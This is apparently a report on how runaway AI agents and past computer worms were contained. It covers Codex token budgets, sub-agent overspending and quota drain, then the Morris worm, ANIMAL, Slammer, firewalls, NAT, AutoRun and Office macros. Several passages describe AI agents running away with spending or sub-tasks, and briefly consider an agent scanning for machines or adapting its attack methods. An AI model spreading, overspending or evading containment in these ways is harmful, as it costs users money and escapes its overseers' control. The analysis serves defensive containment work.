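Sub-agents that share one total can still overspend if they check it at the same moment. Suppose $10 is left and three sub-agents check the total at once. Each sees enough money for an $8 job, and together they spend $24. Khan reproduced this kind of error in Python, and the sub-agents went over budget in all 30 trials. When the counter let only one of them check and deduct at a time, they never overspent. For a single agent, a four-line counter worked as well as the elaborate system Khan had built.

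Another difficulty for agent budgets is that nobody knows exactly what a model call will cost until it finishes, whereas a new process always counts as one toward a cap. Khan's system therefore sets aside a cautious estimate before each call. By default it reserved four to six times what the calls actually cost, so it can refuse work while most of the budget is unspent. Even this estimate can be too low for models that reason at length before answering, because companies charge for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output length doesn't cover.

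In the summer of 2026, Codex gained a token budget that an agent shares with its sub-agents. Codex adds up the tokens used by every thread in a run, reminds the agent as the budget shrinks, and ends its turns when nothing is left (Vaughan, 2026, *Rollout Token Budgets*). A sample configuration for a cautious user limits an exploratory session to 50,000 tokens and sends the first reminder when 40,000 remain (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets*).

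The feature arrived in version 0.142.0, and the agent in the $78,000 case reportedly ran on a test build of version 0.144.0, so the budget was probably available to that user, but the sample settings include a line to switch it on. OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* does describe other restrictions that apply by default, which turn off network access and typically confine the agent to the current project. Hundreds of child tasks could in principle run within those restrictions, because they govern what an agent may access.

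### When the subscription runs out

Several runaway agents have hit the usage allowance in a monthly plan. Companies set these allowances largely to price their service, so they contain runaway agents only incidentally. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.6*, reports that a Codex session got stuck restarting itself on 29 July 2026 and made about 25,000 calls without producing anything, which used up the user's entire allowance for the period. Another post, *Codex Chronicle generated 572 background summaries overnight and consumed quota*, describes a background feature that also consumed quota while its owner wasn't using it.

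In both cases the user lost access to a service for a while but avoided an open-ended bill. The allowance didn't fix the fault, however, and running out of it stopped the user's own work as well as the runaway process. In June 2026 many Codex users lost their allowances this way at the same time, some after sending one message. Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI traced the drain to several faults, including the splitting of jobs into unnecessary sub-tasks, repeated background retries and errors in counting use. OpenAI restored everyone's allowance twice, the first time before it had announced the causes, so any fault still active then could use up the full allowance again.

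Spending limits sometimes fail outright. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, also a forum post, describes roughly $453 in charges in one day after a plan's allowance had run out. The user's July bill came to $812.47, although the account's limit was set to $600.

A low default for spending would interrupt some intended work. The heavy user in the Tom's Hardware report was Peter Steinberger, a developer employed by OpenAI, whose team of three ran about 100 Codex instances and used $1.3 million worth of tokens in 30 days, at OpenAI's expense. On one day they used nearly $20,000 worth, all for work they wanted done. But people who plan to spend that much can raise the limit beforehand, and an agent that stops cleanly at its budget can often continue once someone adds more, whereas the package builds that failed under systemd's caps crashed. A low default that users can easily raise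 therefore looks easier to justify for agents' spending than it was for processes.

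## What stopped the Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. The worm exploited flaws in the mail program sendmail and in the finger server, a program that provides information about a machine's users. It also spread by guessing passwords and by using connections between machines that accepted each other's logins without a password. It destroyed no files, but it made some machines unusable by running too many copies of itself. Within two days it had nearly disappeared.

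### Wednesday night

The earliest times are uncertain. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) reports that Cornell's mail logs show the worm starting just before 5:02 p.m. Eastern time and reaching a second Cornell machine two minutes later, though other people believed it started at MIT. The chronology in *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) has it reaching the RAND Corporation in California at 6:30 p.m., but Seeley gives 6:24 p.m. Pacific time, which is 9:24 p.m. Eastern. The 6:30 entry is probably a Pacific time that someone forgot to convert. All times below are Eastern.

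At 10:04 p.m. the worm entered a gateway machine at the University of California, Berkeley, where two programmers soon noticed the unusual load. By 11:40 Berkeley's staff understood two of the ways it spread and had begun shutting off network services. People at MIT's Media Lab also saw strange processes that evening, but mistook them for "a local runaway program", killed them and went out to dinner. They worked out only afterwards that a self-copying program was arriving by mail.

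Seeley recorded the worm's effect on the main computer science machine at the University of Utah, which it entered at 11:49 p.m. The machine's load average, the number of jobs waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of night. It reached 5 at 12:21 a.m. and 16 at 1:01. At 1:06, 77 minutes after the first infection, the machine hit its maximum of 100 runnable processes and became unusable. This limit seems to have applied to the whole machine, so it restricted everyone's programs along with the worm's. An administrator, Jeff Forys, killed the worm's copies at 1:20, but new ones pushed the load to 27 within about twenty minutes, and he shut the machine down at 1:49.

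### Why the copies piled up

Morris had written a rule to prevent this crowding. A new copy looked for another one on the same machine, and if it found one, a random draw decided which of the two would quit. But one copy in seven skipped the check and stayed indefinitely. Spafford considers these "immortal" copies the likely main cause of the overload. He suggests Morris may have made some copies skip the check in case administrators planted a fake copy to make the real ones quit.

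A machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m., or about 30 an hour. If all of them had succeeded, the one-in-seven rule would have left about 32 permanent copies by morning, even if the rest of the check had worked perfectly. At the same rate, Utah's machine would have had only five or six permanent copies after 77 minutes. Either the worm was attacking Utah much more often or other faults mattered too.

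The worm's rule for limiting the number of copies on a machine had several faults. A copy selected to quit kept working for at least 15 minutes, by Seeley's estimate, and attacked at least eight more machines before it stopped. New copies did not inherit their parent's list of infected machines, so they attacked the parent's machine again. Eichin and Rochlis found that the check for other copies often failed when several started within a few seconds of each other, or when a machine was too slow to answer in time. Since extra copies slowed a machine down, the check was least reliable on the most crowded machines.

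Eichin and Rochlis call the worm's reinfection faults "critical" to its failure, because the overloaded machines slowed down, and administrators noticed and fought back. People watching only the network might have missed the worm for much longer. The Defense Communications Agency, which monitored the two main networks involved, saw what looked like routine activity, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), the record of a meeting held six days after the release.

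The effect on the spread is less clear. Network overloading was slowing the worm at 4 a.m. on Thursday, according to an entry in that meeting's chronology based on the account of the astronomer Clifford Stoll. Crashed machines also could not pass it on. But Eichin and Rochlis point out that a machine with many copies attacked others faster, because each copy went through its targets in a different order. Even if overloading slowed the worm, it did not stop it, since machines at Georgia Tech caught it around 7 a.m.

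Overload also delayed the people trying to respond. At 7:30 a.m., Purdue University's infected machines were too slow for Spafford to read his mail, which included a warning and a patch. He assumed an old hardware fault had come back and asked for a restart.

### Thursday and Friday

Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center sent the first public warning to a mailing list at 2:28 a.m. on Thursday, naming five affected institutions. At 5:54 a.m. Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out a patch for sendmail and advised administrators to rename the compiler and loader, which together turn source code into a runnable program. Spafford read Bostic's message at 8:18 and forwarded it to more than 30 administrators and several mailing lists. Most of the recipients had not heard of the worm before.

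The sendmail patch left the other routes open. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had disconnected itself at 4:48 a.m., patched one machine and reconnected it as a test, and the worm got back in. Staff at Purdue discovered the same problem at 2:50 p.m., and Spafford then published a warning. He notes that people at Berkeley and MIT had known for over 12 hours that the patch was insufficient but had not told everyone else.

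Edward Wang at Berkeley had worked out the finger flaw shortly after 8 a.m., but his message to a colleague went unread for about 12 hours, so groups at Purdue and MIT had to rediscover it that evening. Bostic posted a fix at 10:18 p.m., but it arrived corrupted at many sites, which did not get a usable copy until Friday. An hour before his post, Purdue's staff had confirmed a simpler remedy. If an administrator created a directory with the same name as one of the worm's files, the worm could not install itself.

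The Defense Communications Agency cut the mail bridges between Arpanet, the research network, and Milnet, the military one, at 11:30 a.m. on Thursday. It restored them at 11 a.m. on Friday. According to Stoll, the worm was "pretty much eliminated" by 6 p.m. that day. Stray copies kept trying to infect machines until early December.

### How many machines it infected

Stoll estimated that the worm had infected more than 15 Arpanet machines by 1 a.m. on Thursday and about 1,000 machines by 4 a.m. These figures imply that the number of infected machines doubled about every half hour, but they are rough and may not cover the same group of machines.

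The best-known total, 6,000 infected machines, began as a guess. On Thursday night, two MIT managers estimated in a television interview that the worm had infected 10 percent of the university's 2,000 machines. Reporters applied that share to the 60,000 machines on the internet. Eichin and Rochlis, who worked with the two managers, write that the 10 percent "was a pure guess". Some news reports explained this, while others stated that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

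Spafford's estimate of the number of infected machines rose from fewer than 3,000, or less than 5 percent, in *The Internet Worm Incident* to between 3,000 and 6,000 in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003). A Stanford administrator reported at the time that the worm had reached most of the campus's Unix machines, of which there were apparently some 2,500. If that is right, Stanford alone had well over a thousand infections, which makes the lowest estimates look doubtful. Orman notes in *The Morris Worm* (2003) that administrators repaired their own machines and nobody systematically mapped where the worm had been, so a better count is unlikely.

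### Which measures worked

Eichin and Rochlis rated how well the main countermeasures worked. The table combines their ratings with the times from the chronologies and the types of ending used throughout this report.

| Measure | When it began | How well it worked | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a site completely | Late Wednesday evening | Very well for that site | Emergency shutdown |
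| Shutting off mail | Around midnight on Wednesday | Hardly at all | Emergency shutdown |
| Patching sendmail | 5:54 a.m. Thursday | Only alongside other fixes | Targeted defence |
| Renaming the compiler and loader | 5:54 a.m. Thursday | Well | Targeted defence |
| Creating the blocking directory | 9:20 p.m. Thursday | Well | Targeted defence |
| Fixing the finger server | 10:18 p.m. Thursday | Only alongside other fixes | Targeted defence |

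Renaming the compiler was probably the most useful of the early measures. The worm had to compile part of itself on every machine it entered, so this change blocked it whichever route it used. The change was available 16 hours before the finger fix, and administrators could apply it without understanding the worm. Users could still run the compiler under its new name.

The renaming was a targeted defence, even though it looks like a change to infrastructure, because Bostic recommended it in response to this worm. Not having a compiler could also protect a machine by accident. Orman describes such machines as dead ends for the worm and suggests that they may have included the guarded gateway machines at some large sites. This protection counts as general hardening if administrators had left the compiler off for security, and as incidental if they had other reasons.

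Nobody recorded how many sites renamed their compilers, installed the patches or disconnected, so it is impossible to say how much each measure contributed to the worm's decline. There is some evidence of when the decline happened. On the first night, machines at the University of Pennsylvania, none of them susceptible, logged 210 infection attempts in 12 hours. At 11 p.m. on Thursday, the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory connected a machine to Milnet that it had specially prepared to catch a copy of the worm, but none arrived until 12:30 a.m. on Saturday. The bridges to Arpanet were closed for the first 12 hours of that wait, which may explain part of the delay, but they were open for the remaining 13 and a half. If disconnection alone had been holding the worm back, one would expect it to surge when the bridges reopened, but it did not.

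People ended the Morris worm outbreak by studying the worm and publishing ways to block it. There is little evidence that infrastructure changes stopped it, unless emergency disconnections count as such changes. Participants in the post-mortem meeting credited the speed of the response almost entirely to an informal group of Unix experts who already knew each other, because no official body existed to coordinate a response.

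### The cost of disconnecting

Those experts mostly worked over the same network the worm was using. Each site that disconnected stopped receiving fixes, and if it normally relayed mail for other sites, it stopped passing on warnings too.

At 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, more than two hours before Bostic's message, Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had phoned, anonymously posted a short list of ways to stop the worm. The list covered the finger flaw, which nobody fighting the worm had yet identified. The message reached a mail relay 13 minutes later and stayed there for nearly 47 hours, according to the routing record that Eichin and Rochlis print. That agrees with Seeley's "almost two days", although Eichin and Rochlis themselves put the delay at 20 hours. The message arrived at Project Athena, MIT's campus computing project, at 5:59 a.m. on Saturday, about 12 hours after Stoll considered the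 outbreak over.

Seeley says the relay's operators had shut it down to combat the worm, and Eichin and Rochlis think this probably caused the delay. Spafford instead blames the load on networks and machines. Both may have contributed, since other messages were also late. The warning that Spafford forwarded at 8:18 a.m. on Thursday did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m.

Eichin and Rochlis call shutting off mail a "serious mistake". A machine without mail was still exposed, because the worm could also enter through the finger server or with a guessed password, and its administrators no longer heard how to protect it. A notice shown to users at the Media Lab early on Thursday said mail would stay off until someone found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email".

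Complete disconnection did at least keep the worm out. Livermore also shows that it could cause fairly little disruption at a site with another way to get information. Its staff stayed in touch with Berkeley by telephone, had fixes on their machines by Thursday afternoon, and rejoined the wider network at noon on Friday. MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside connections, and their teams exchanged code while they analyzed the worm. The computer maker DEC also kept mail running at its Palo Alto research site. Dark Reading's *The Morris Worm Turns 30* describes how Paul Vixie, who worked there, stayed up all night reading reports from other places.

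Closing the bridges to Milnet is harder to justify. The worm had entered a machine at the Ballistic Research Laboratory, a Milnet site, at 11:45 p.m. on Wednesday, almost 12 hours before the agency acted. The closure could only reduce further traffic between the two networks, and it blocked mail about the fixes for most of a day. The Defense Department had once planned a milder restriction that would let only mail cross between the networks, but Orman notes that it would have let the sendmail attack through.

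Some of the disruption lasted much longer than the outbreak. According to Seeley, closed gateways delayed mail by up to several days, so some projects missed deadlines and others lost research time. More than three weeks after the worm's release, some sites were still offline because their administrators did not trust the network. Participants in the post-mortem recommended a bank of telephone lines that would play recorded information about fixes, so that the next response would not depend on the network under attack.

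At the end of November the Defense Communications Agency cut the links between the two networks again, this time because of an intruder, and called the cut a "test". Two days of confusion followed. Coming so soon after the worm, this incident prompted the Defense Department's research agency to fund the Computer Emergency Response Team, a central contact point for such emergencies.

### Machines the worm could not use

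The worm could run only on Sun-3 workstations and DEC's VAX machines, and only if they used a version of Unix derived from Berkeley's. These were the most popular types of computer on the internet, but Eichin and Rochlis write that most machines on the network "were never in danger". Their owners had bought other systems for reasons unrelated to the worm, so this is the clearest case of incidental containment in the outbreak.

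In his 2003 paper, Spafford says the worm reached at most 10 percent of machines "because of a diversity of operating systems". That is plausible, but nobody knows how many machines were susceptible. The worm nearly ran out of targets if about 10 percent of the internet was susceptible, whereas countermeasures saved most of the susceptible machines if the figure was 30 percent. In either case, diversity limited the outbreak's maximum size but did not remove the worm from infected VAXes. It also slowed this worm less than it would slow one that guessed addresses at random, because this worm took the names of likely targets from files on each machine it entered.

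Smaller accidents protected particular places. The worm gave priority to gateways, but MIT's routers ran software written at the university instead of Unix. It usually ignored machines that refused a remote login connection, so it passed over Project Athena's central mail machine, which was vulnerable. One laboratory at the research institute SRI largely escaped because its machines kept few records of other computers for the worm to read. Elsewhere at SRI, staff shut down more than 120 machines and found the worm on a third to a half of them.

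Other sites had deliberately protected themselves against attacks in general. The worm's sendmail attack relied on a debugging option that was on by default in both Berkeley's and Sun's software, even though several people had reported the problem to Berkeley years earlier. Project Athena had turned the option off. The Ballistic Research Laboratory followed an Army rule that every computer must defend its own network connection, and the worm attacked only one or two of its machines.

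Incompatibility protects machines from worms only until someone writes a worm that can run on them. Many users of DECnet, DEC's networking system, escaped the Morris worm because it could not travel over their connections. About a year later, a different worm, WANK, spread through DECnet sites on some research networks, as Orman recounts.

Shortly after the outbreak, Spafford argued against promoting incompatible software as a defence. Uniformity had helped the worm, but it also helped the people fighting it. Because so many sites ran the same system and had its source code, experts across the country could study the worm together, and a patch written at Berkeley would work at Purdue. Splitting users among many systems would have left fewer people able to help with each one. Spafford was arguing about deliberate policy, so this does not contradict his later view that the existing variety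 limited the damage.

### The lessons Spafford thinks people ignored

By 2003 Spafford had concluded that the profession had either failed to learn from the worm or failed to value what it learned. Software still shipped with buffer overflows, the kind of flaw the worm had exploited in the finger server, in which oversized input overwrites a program's memory. He attributed more than a quarter of newly reported security flaws to them. Machines still trusted each other too readily. Vendors had left sendmail's debugging option on in 1988 to spare themselves requests for help, and for much the same reason Windows came with network services switched on that most people did not need.

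He was also disappointed with how people handled outbreaks. Administrators still often learned of new problems from mailing lists or newspapers, and the response team set up after the worm sometimes announced problems weeks after they had appeared on the lists. He thought the response in 1988 had shown that many groups working together do better than a single centre. He worried most about communication, because telephone calls were beginning to travel over the internet, and a worm that disabled routers and power systems could prevent the people trying to stop it from reaching one another.

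Most of these complaints appear again in Spafford's *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), a post on the blog of CERIAS, Purdue's security research centre. Organisations still hid break-ins, and an intruder who got into one machine could still move easily to others. Fewer operating systems and types of processor were in common use, which weakened the accidental barrier that had limited the worm in 1988. Spafford accepted that there were economic reasons for fewer platforms, but said that people seldom considered when to reuse an existing system and when to build a new one.

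## Closed ports, default firewalls and withdrawn features

Twelve years before the Morris worm, a self-copying game named ANIMAL stopped spreading on UNIVAC mainframes because the manufacturer changed the operating system for unrelated reasons.

### A game that stopped copying itself

In 1974 John Walker, a programmer at an American engineering company, wrote a game in which the player thought of an animal and the program asked questions until it could guess which one. Other UNIVAC users wanted copies, and Walker had to write each one to magnetic tape and mail it. In January 1975 he wrote a routine called PERVADE to distribute the game automatically.

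While someone played the game, PERVADE checked every directory that person could reach and copied the current version into any that had no copy or only an older one. Other people shared some of these directories, and when they played, the game spread to theirs. Once someone with system privileges played, the game entered the system library, and within days every directory on the machine had a copy. People carried it to other machines on the tapes that UNIVAC sites regularly exchanged, so it acted as a worm only when it moved between accounts. A week after its release in San Francisco, it was well established on a machine near Washington, D.C. On that machine, typing a directory's name started the newest program in it, so an engineer who wanted a thermal design program might instead get the game's request to think of an animal.

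In 1976 Univac released a new version of the operating system, which changed the format of the tables that PERVADE checked before copying anything. Walker had made the checks strict so that the game would never overwrite someone else's files. On the new system no file passed them, so PERVADE exited without copying, though the game still worked. According to Walker's *The Animal Episode*, Univac had designed the change before he wrote PERVADE, so it can't have been a response to the game. The new format did not make copying harder, and a small modification would have got PERVADE working again, but Walker no longer worked with UNIVAC machines and nobody else made the change.

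This may be the clearest case of incidental containment on record, because the change had a stated reason and directly ended the copying. Almost all the evidence comes from Walker, who told the story in a 1985 letter to Scientific American, about ten years after the events. He gave no counts of copies, but he enclosed the source code and an account written at the time. His caution also helped end the copying, because a program with looser checks might have misread the new tables and kept writing.

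The magazine had just printed a different ending, in which somebody released a second ANIMAL that replaced all the old copies and then deleted itself on a set date. Walker says his colleagues discussed such a program but nobody needed it. He had doubted it would work, because one surviving copy on an archive tape could start the spread again. Within ten years, people were retelling an accidental ending as a targeted defence, which is a reason to be wary of outbreak stories that lack documents from the time.

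### Slammer and the port that closed too late

A port is a numbered entry point through which a program receives network traffic. Slammer, a worm released on 25 January 2003, used port 1434, where Microsoft's database software SQL Server accepted requests. It exploited a buffer overflow that Microsoft had released a patch for the year before.

Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes. It used UDP, which sends packets without opening a connection, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its network link allowed. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer before it could send its code. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated an early average of 4,000 scans a second per machine and a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. They counted almost 75,000 infected addresses in the first half hour, which they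 considered a lower bound. For 75,000 vulnerable machines and 4,000 scans a second, the growth equation gives a doubling time of about ten seconds, so the estimates are reasonably consistent.

After about three minutes, Slammer was making 55 million scans a second, and the rate stopped climbing. Copies behind the same network link were competing for its capacity, much like copies that share one account's allowance. Divided among 75,000 machines, that rate comes to about 730 scans a second each, less than a fifth of the early average. Some networks failed completely under the load. This limit was accidental and came too late to save many machines, since Slammer reached more than 90 percent of its potential victims within ten minutes.

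Slammer did most of its damage through the traffic it generated. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) mentions cancelled flights, cash machines that stopped working, and failed data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Within an hour, many network operators had started blocking traffic to port 1434. Slammer was an ideal worm to block this way, because its packets were easy to recognise and few people needed the port for anything essential. If it had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm.

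The blocks brought the traffic under control, but Moore and colleagues write that filtering "did nothing to limit the worm's spread", because almost every susceptible machine was already infected when the first filters went in. They add that administrators could identify infected machines only because these kept scanning. A similar worm that stopped scanning after ten minutes might have left tens of thousands of compromised machines undetected.

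### The firewall in Windows XP

Closing a port works much better before a worm appears. Windows XP included a firewall that could do this, but Microsoft shipped it switched off. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread among Windows machines through a service that accepted network connections. A year later, Microsoft released Service Pack 2, an update that turned the firewall on for both new installations and upgrades. Andersen and Abella (2004) explain in *Part 2* of Microsoft's guide to the update that turning the firewall on by hand had "proved too difficult for many users".

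The firewall is stateful, which means it tracks the connections the computer has started. Microsoft's *The Cable Guy* (2004) explains that it lets in replies to the computer's own requests and any traffic that someone has specifically allowed, and drops everything else. A worm's scan is an unrequested connection, so it never reaches the flawed service behind the firewall. This works even if the owner hasn't installed the patch or nobody has yet discovered the flaw. It would also work against an AI agent looking for machines to break into, because the rule depends on who started the connection.

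In the growth equation, a firewall lowers *p*, the chance that a scan finds a machine it can infect. If firewalls hid nine in ten of the vulnerable machines, a randomly scanning worm would spread a tenth as fast, and each copy would infect a tenth as many machines. That might still not end an outbreak, since a copy of Code Red running for sixteen days would infect about 70 machines instead of 700. Unlike the virus throttle, which mostly protects other people's machines, a firewall protects the machine it runs on.

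Andersen and Abella write that a firewall on by default would have greatly reduced Blaster's impact, whether or not people had installed the patches. The mechanism makes this plausible, but it is Microsoft's own judgement about something that did not happen. Even a measured fall in infections after Service Pack 2 would be hard to credit to the firewall alone, because the update made many other changes, such as disabling a rarely used messaging service that accepted network connections and stopping most anonymous remote calls to Windows components.

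The firewall had gaps too. Programs that need to receive connections, such as some games and file-sharing tools, require exceptions, and anyone with administrator rights could approve one when Windows displayed a prompt. By default, the exception for sharing files and printers allowed connections only from the local network, so an infected laptop brought into an office could still reach other computers there through it. The default also inconvenienced administrators, because several of Microsoft's own remote management tools stopped working until somebody opened a port for them.

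### The cap on half-open connections

Service Pack 2 also limited half-open outgoing connections, in which a computer has asked another to connect but has not had an answer. Windows allowed only a small number of these at once, usually given as ten, and queued further attempts, which it released at a fixed rate. Ordinary browsing seldom reached the limit because a working website normally answers in a fraction of a second. A worm that tries random addresses mostly gets no answer, so its attempts soon fill the available slots. Windows logged an event when the limit was reached, which could alert an administrator to an infection.

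How much this slowed a worm depends on details that Microsoft's guide leaves out. If each unanswered attempt held its slot for 20 seconds, ten slots would allow one attempt every two seconds. Code Red, which made 6 scans a second, would then have slowed twelvefold and doubled about every four and a half hours. But LIACS's *Maximum Half-Open TCP Connections*, a help page for users of file-sharing software, describes the limit as ten attempts per second, which would not have slowed Code Red. Slammer spread over UDP, which has no connections to count, so the cap would not have slowed it under either reading.

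The same page includes a complaint that the cap slowed BitComet, a file-sharing program that contacts many computers in a short time. Andersen and Abella had warned only that certain security tools would run more slowly. Some users altered a Windows system file to raise the cap.

Microsoft dropped the cap in 2009, in the second service pack for Windows Vista, the successor to XP. *Notable Changes in Windows Server 2008 SP2 and Windows Vista SP2* lists the removal. An archived Microsoft support article, *How to enable the half-open TCP connections limit in Windows Vista*, shows that the mechanism was still present but switched off, and that administrators could turn it back on. The reason usually given is compatibility with applications. That explanation is second-hand, from the hobbyist site SpeedGuide, which attributes it to Microsoft, but it fits the complaints about file sharing. Systemd's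 maintainers raised their process caps for much the same reason. The firewall stayed on, perhaps because individual programs can request exceptions, whereas the cap applied to the whole machine.

### Routers that share one address

Home routers also block unrequested connections, but as a side effect of letting several devices share one internet address. Internet providers usually give each household a single address because the older addressing system has too few for every device. Each device also has a private address that works only within the home network.

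Network address translation was designed to save addresses by letting several devices share one, so any worm it keeps out is a case of incidental containment. When a laptop opens a website, the router replaces the laptop's private address with the shared one and records which device is waiting for a reply. It uses that record to pass the reply to the laptop. A worm's scan from outside matches no record, so the router normally discards it.

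It is hard to know how many infections these routers have prevented, because a discarded scan leaves no trace on the computers behind the router. The routers do not stop a user from downloading something harmful, and a computer that catches a worm elsewhere can pass it to others in the home. Owners can forward incoming connections on chosen ports to a particular device, and many routers let programs set this up automatically. The protection also depends on the shortage of addresses. The newer system, IPv6, has enough for every device to have its own, so a home connection that uses it needs an actual firewall in the router to get the same protection. For now, a home computer running an AI model is usually unreachable from outside unless it makes the first connection.

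### AutoRun

Some worms arrived on USB sticks, bypassing firewalls and routers. AutoRun, a Windows feature meant to make installing software easier, started a program from a disc or USB stick when someone inserted it, without asking first. The Register (2011) reported that malicious programs had abused AutoRun for more than a decade and that several families, including the Conficker worm, had become prominent largely because of it.

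In April 2009 Microsoft announced that Windows 7 would no longer use AutoRun for USB sticks. Later that year it released the same change for XP and Vista, but users had to find and install the update themselves. In February 2011 it began offering the update through Windows' regular update service, first as an optional item and later as an automatic one, according to Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011).

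Microsoft labelled the AutoRun update a "non-security update" because it reserved the term "security update" for fixes to accidental flaws, and AutoRun worked as designed (Shostack, 2011, *Deeper insight into the security advisory 967940 update*). The update was still meant to stop misuse of AutoRun, so it was general hardening despite the label. CDs and DVDs kept the old behaviour, partly because people burn discs less often than they plug in USB sticks.

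By May 2011, Microsoft's malware removal tool was finding 59 percent fewer infections per scanned computer on XP than in 2010, and 74 percent fewer on Vista, according to Microsoft's *Autorun-related malware declines and the June 2011 security bulletin release* (2011). These figures cover malware that uses AutoRun as one way to spread. The table shows the decline since January for each version, as reported in l33tdawg's *Autorun infections drop by over one million after Microsoft security update* (2011). The comparison with Windows 7 comes from eTeknix, a technology news site.

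| Version of Windows | How it got the restriction | Change in infections, January to May 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| XP, third service pack | Update service, from February 2011 | Down 62% |
| Vista, first service pack | Update service, from February 2011 | Down 68% |
| Vista, second service pack | Update service, from February 2011 | Down 82% |
| Windows 7 | Built in | Little change |

The new default may not account for all of this fall. Before the results came in, Shostack cautioned that Microsoft could not say how many machines had been "infected because of AutoRun", since most of this malware could also spread in other ways. A general decline in these malware families, for example because antivirus tools were catching more of them, would also have lowered the counts.

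The steady infection rate on Windows 7 is some evidence against a general decline, but that rate was already low. Infopackets' *Microsoft Patches Virus AutoRun Exploit* gives Microsoft's estimate that XP machines were almost ten times as likely as Windows 7 machines to be infected through AutoRun. l33tdawg also reports a significant drop in attempted infections on machines that already had protection. Having fewer infected computers would explain this, because they would write malware to fewer USB sticks and so expose other computers to less of it, but a general decline would produce the same drop.

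The timing is more persuasive. The update had been available for more than a year when Microsoft sent it to everyone, and infections fell sharply within months. Automatic delivery probably explains most of the fall, though nobody can give an exact share. It did not eliminate AutoRun malware, which was the subject of *Old Malware Problem Resurfaces* (Poremba, 2012) in December 2012.

### Office macros

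A macro is a small program stored inside a document. Criminals had long sent Word and Excel files with malicious macros, usually with a message urging the recipient to turn the macros on. Most of these files did not copy themselves, so they are better evidence of how attackers respond to a new default than of how the default affects a worm.

In early 2022, Office macros were among the most common ways for attackers to get into a company's systems. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) cites the security company Netskope's finding that 31 percent of the malware downloads it blocked were malicious Office files. Another company, Expel, found that 82 percent of the incidents it judged to be leading up to ransomware began with a macro-enabled Word file or a zipped script.

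Macros were already off by default, but a user could turn them on with one click on a button above the document, as Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) describes. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove the button for files from the internet. Users would instead see a warning with a link to an explanation, and would have to change a setting in the file's properties to enable the macros.

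*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, from the email security company Proofpoint, reports that malicious use of macros fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022, measured in campaigns, or groups of related malicious messages. Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* gives the underlying numbers for the main type of macro as just under 70 campaigns in October and about 21 in June.

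Most people did not yet have the new default in June. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* dates the start of the main rollout to 27 July 2022, although a preview group had the change from April. Many businesses got it in October or the following January. Microsoft also withdrew the change for a few weeks in July after users complained. Proofpoint's head of threat research, Sherrod DeGrippo, told Computer Weekly that attackers began looking for alternatives when Microsoft announced its plans, and that the July reversal had no notable effect. The announcement therefore seems to have caused much of the early decline.

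Proofpoint's counts also depend heavily on a few large groups. Use of one older type of macro jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually active, and Emotet activity dropped in April. But IBM's security researchers found the same trend in separate data. In 2023 IBM saw 93 percent less spam carrying documents with malicious macros than a year earlier, and almost none after late March.

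The attackers mostly switched to other file types. Campaigns that used archives, disk images or shortcut files rose from about 70 to nearly 200 between October 2021 and June 2022, while the main type of macro campaign fell by about 50. NCSC Ireland (2022), the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, was already warning of new methods in a June advisory. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes criminals constantly experimenting with new methods, none of which had become a reliable standard. That suggests the change made their work harder. The new campaigns may also have tricked fewer people, but neither the campaign counts nor the experimentation is evidence of that.

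The shift away from Office documents has lasted. Keypoint Intelligence reports that they made up 11 percent of the threats HP's security software caught in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 38 percent for scripts and programs. The security company ESET (2026) reports that its detections of ClickFix more than doubled in the first half of 2026. Restricting documents does not affect ClickFix, which uses a fake error message to persuade people to run the attacker's commands themselves.

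Blocking macros by default, together with the announcement of the change, probably caused nearly all of the fall in macro attacks but hardly reduced attacks overall. AutoRun worms were already circulating on USB sticks, and each copy kept trying the same method after it had stopped working, whereas people ran the macro campaigns and could change the next message. ANIMAL stopped for good only because nobody updated it. An AI agent that can revise its own methods might adapt without a person's help.

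### Late changes and old machines

These defaults came years after the problems they addressed. Attackers had used Office macros since the 1990s, and Sophos' *Office macro security* puts Microsoft's delay at 20 years or more, although a setting to block macros already existed. A large part of the reason is that these features had legitimate uses. Shostack writes that Microsoft did not want to shut off AutoRun "without a conversation", because the feature had real benefits and other companies needed time to adapt their products.

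AI agents are newer, so fewer people depend on their riskier features. One such feature is the skill, a package of instructions and sometimes code that an agent can load for a particular job. ESET examined about 900,000 public skills and classed some 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as clearly malicious. Whether an agent asks before loading a stranger's skill is a default setting, much like AutoRun, and changing it now would probably break less than in ten years.

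A new default also doesn't reach many existing machines. Windows XP computers without Service Pack 3 never received the AutoRun update, because Microsoft no longer supported them. The macro block doesn't apply to Office on a Mac, and on Windows a document can still run macros that the user had already enabled. People who never change a setting benefit most from a good default, but they are often also the ones who keep using an old computer for years.

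Old machines can keep a worm going for years. Lecture slides from the internet research centre ICIR (2005) describe Code Red and Nimda, both from 2001, as still endemic in early 2005. A worm doesn't need many vulnerable machines either. Moore and colleagues calculated that one as fast as Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 in under an hour.

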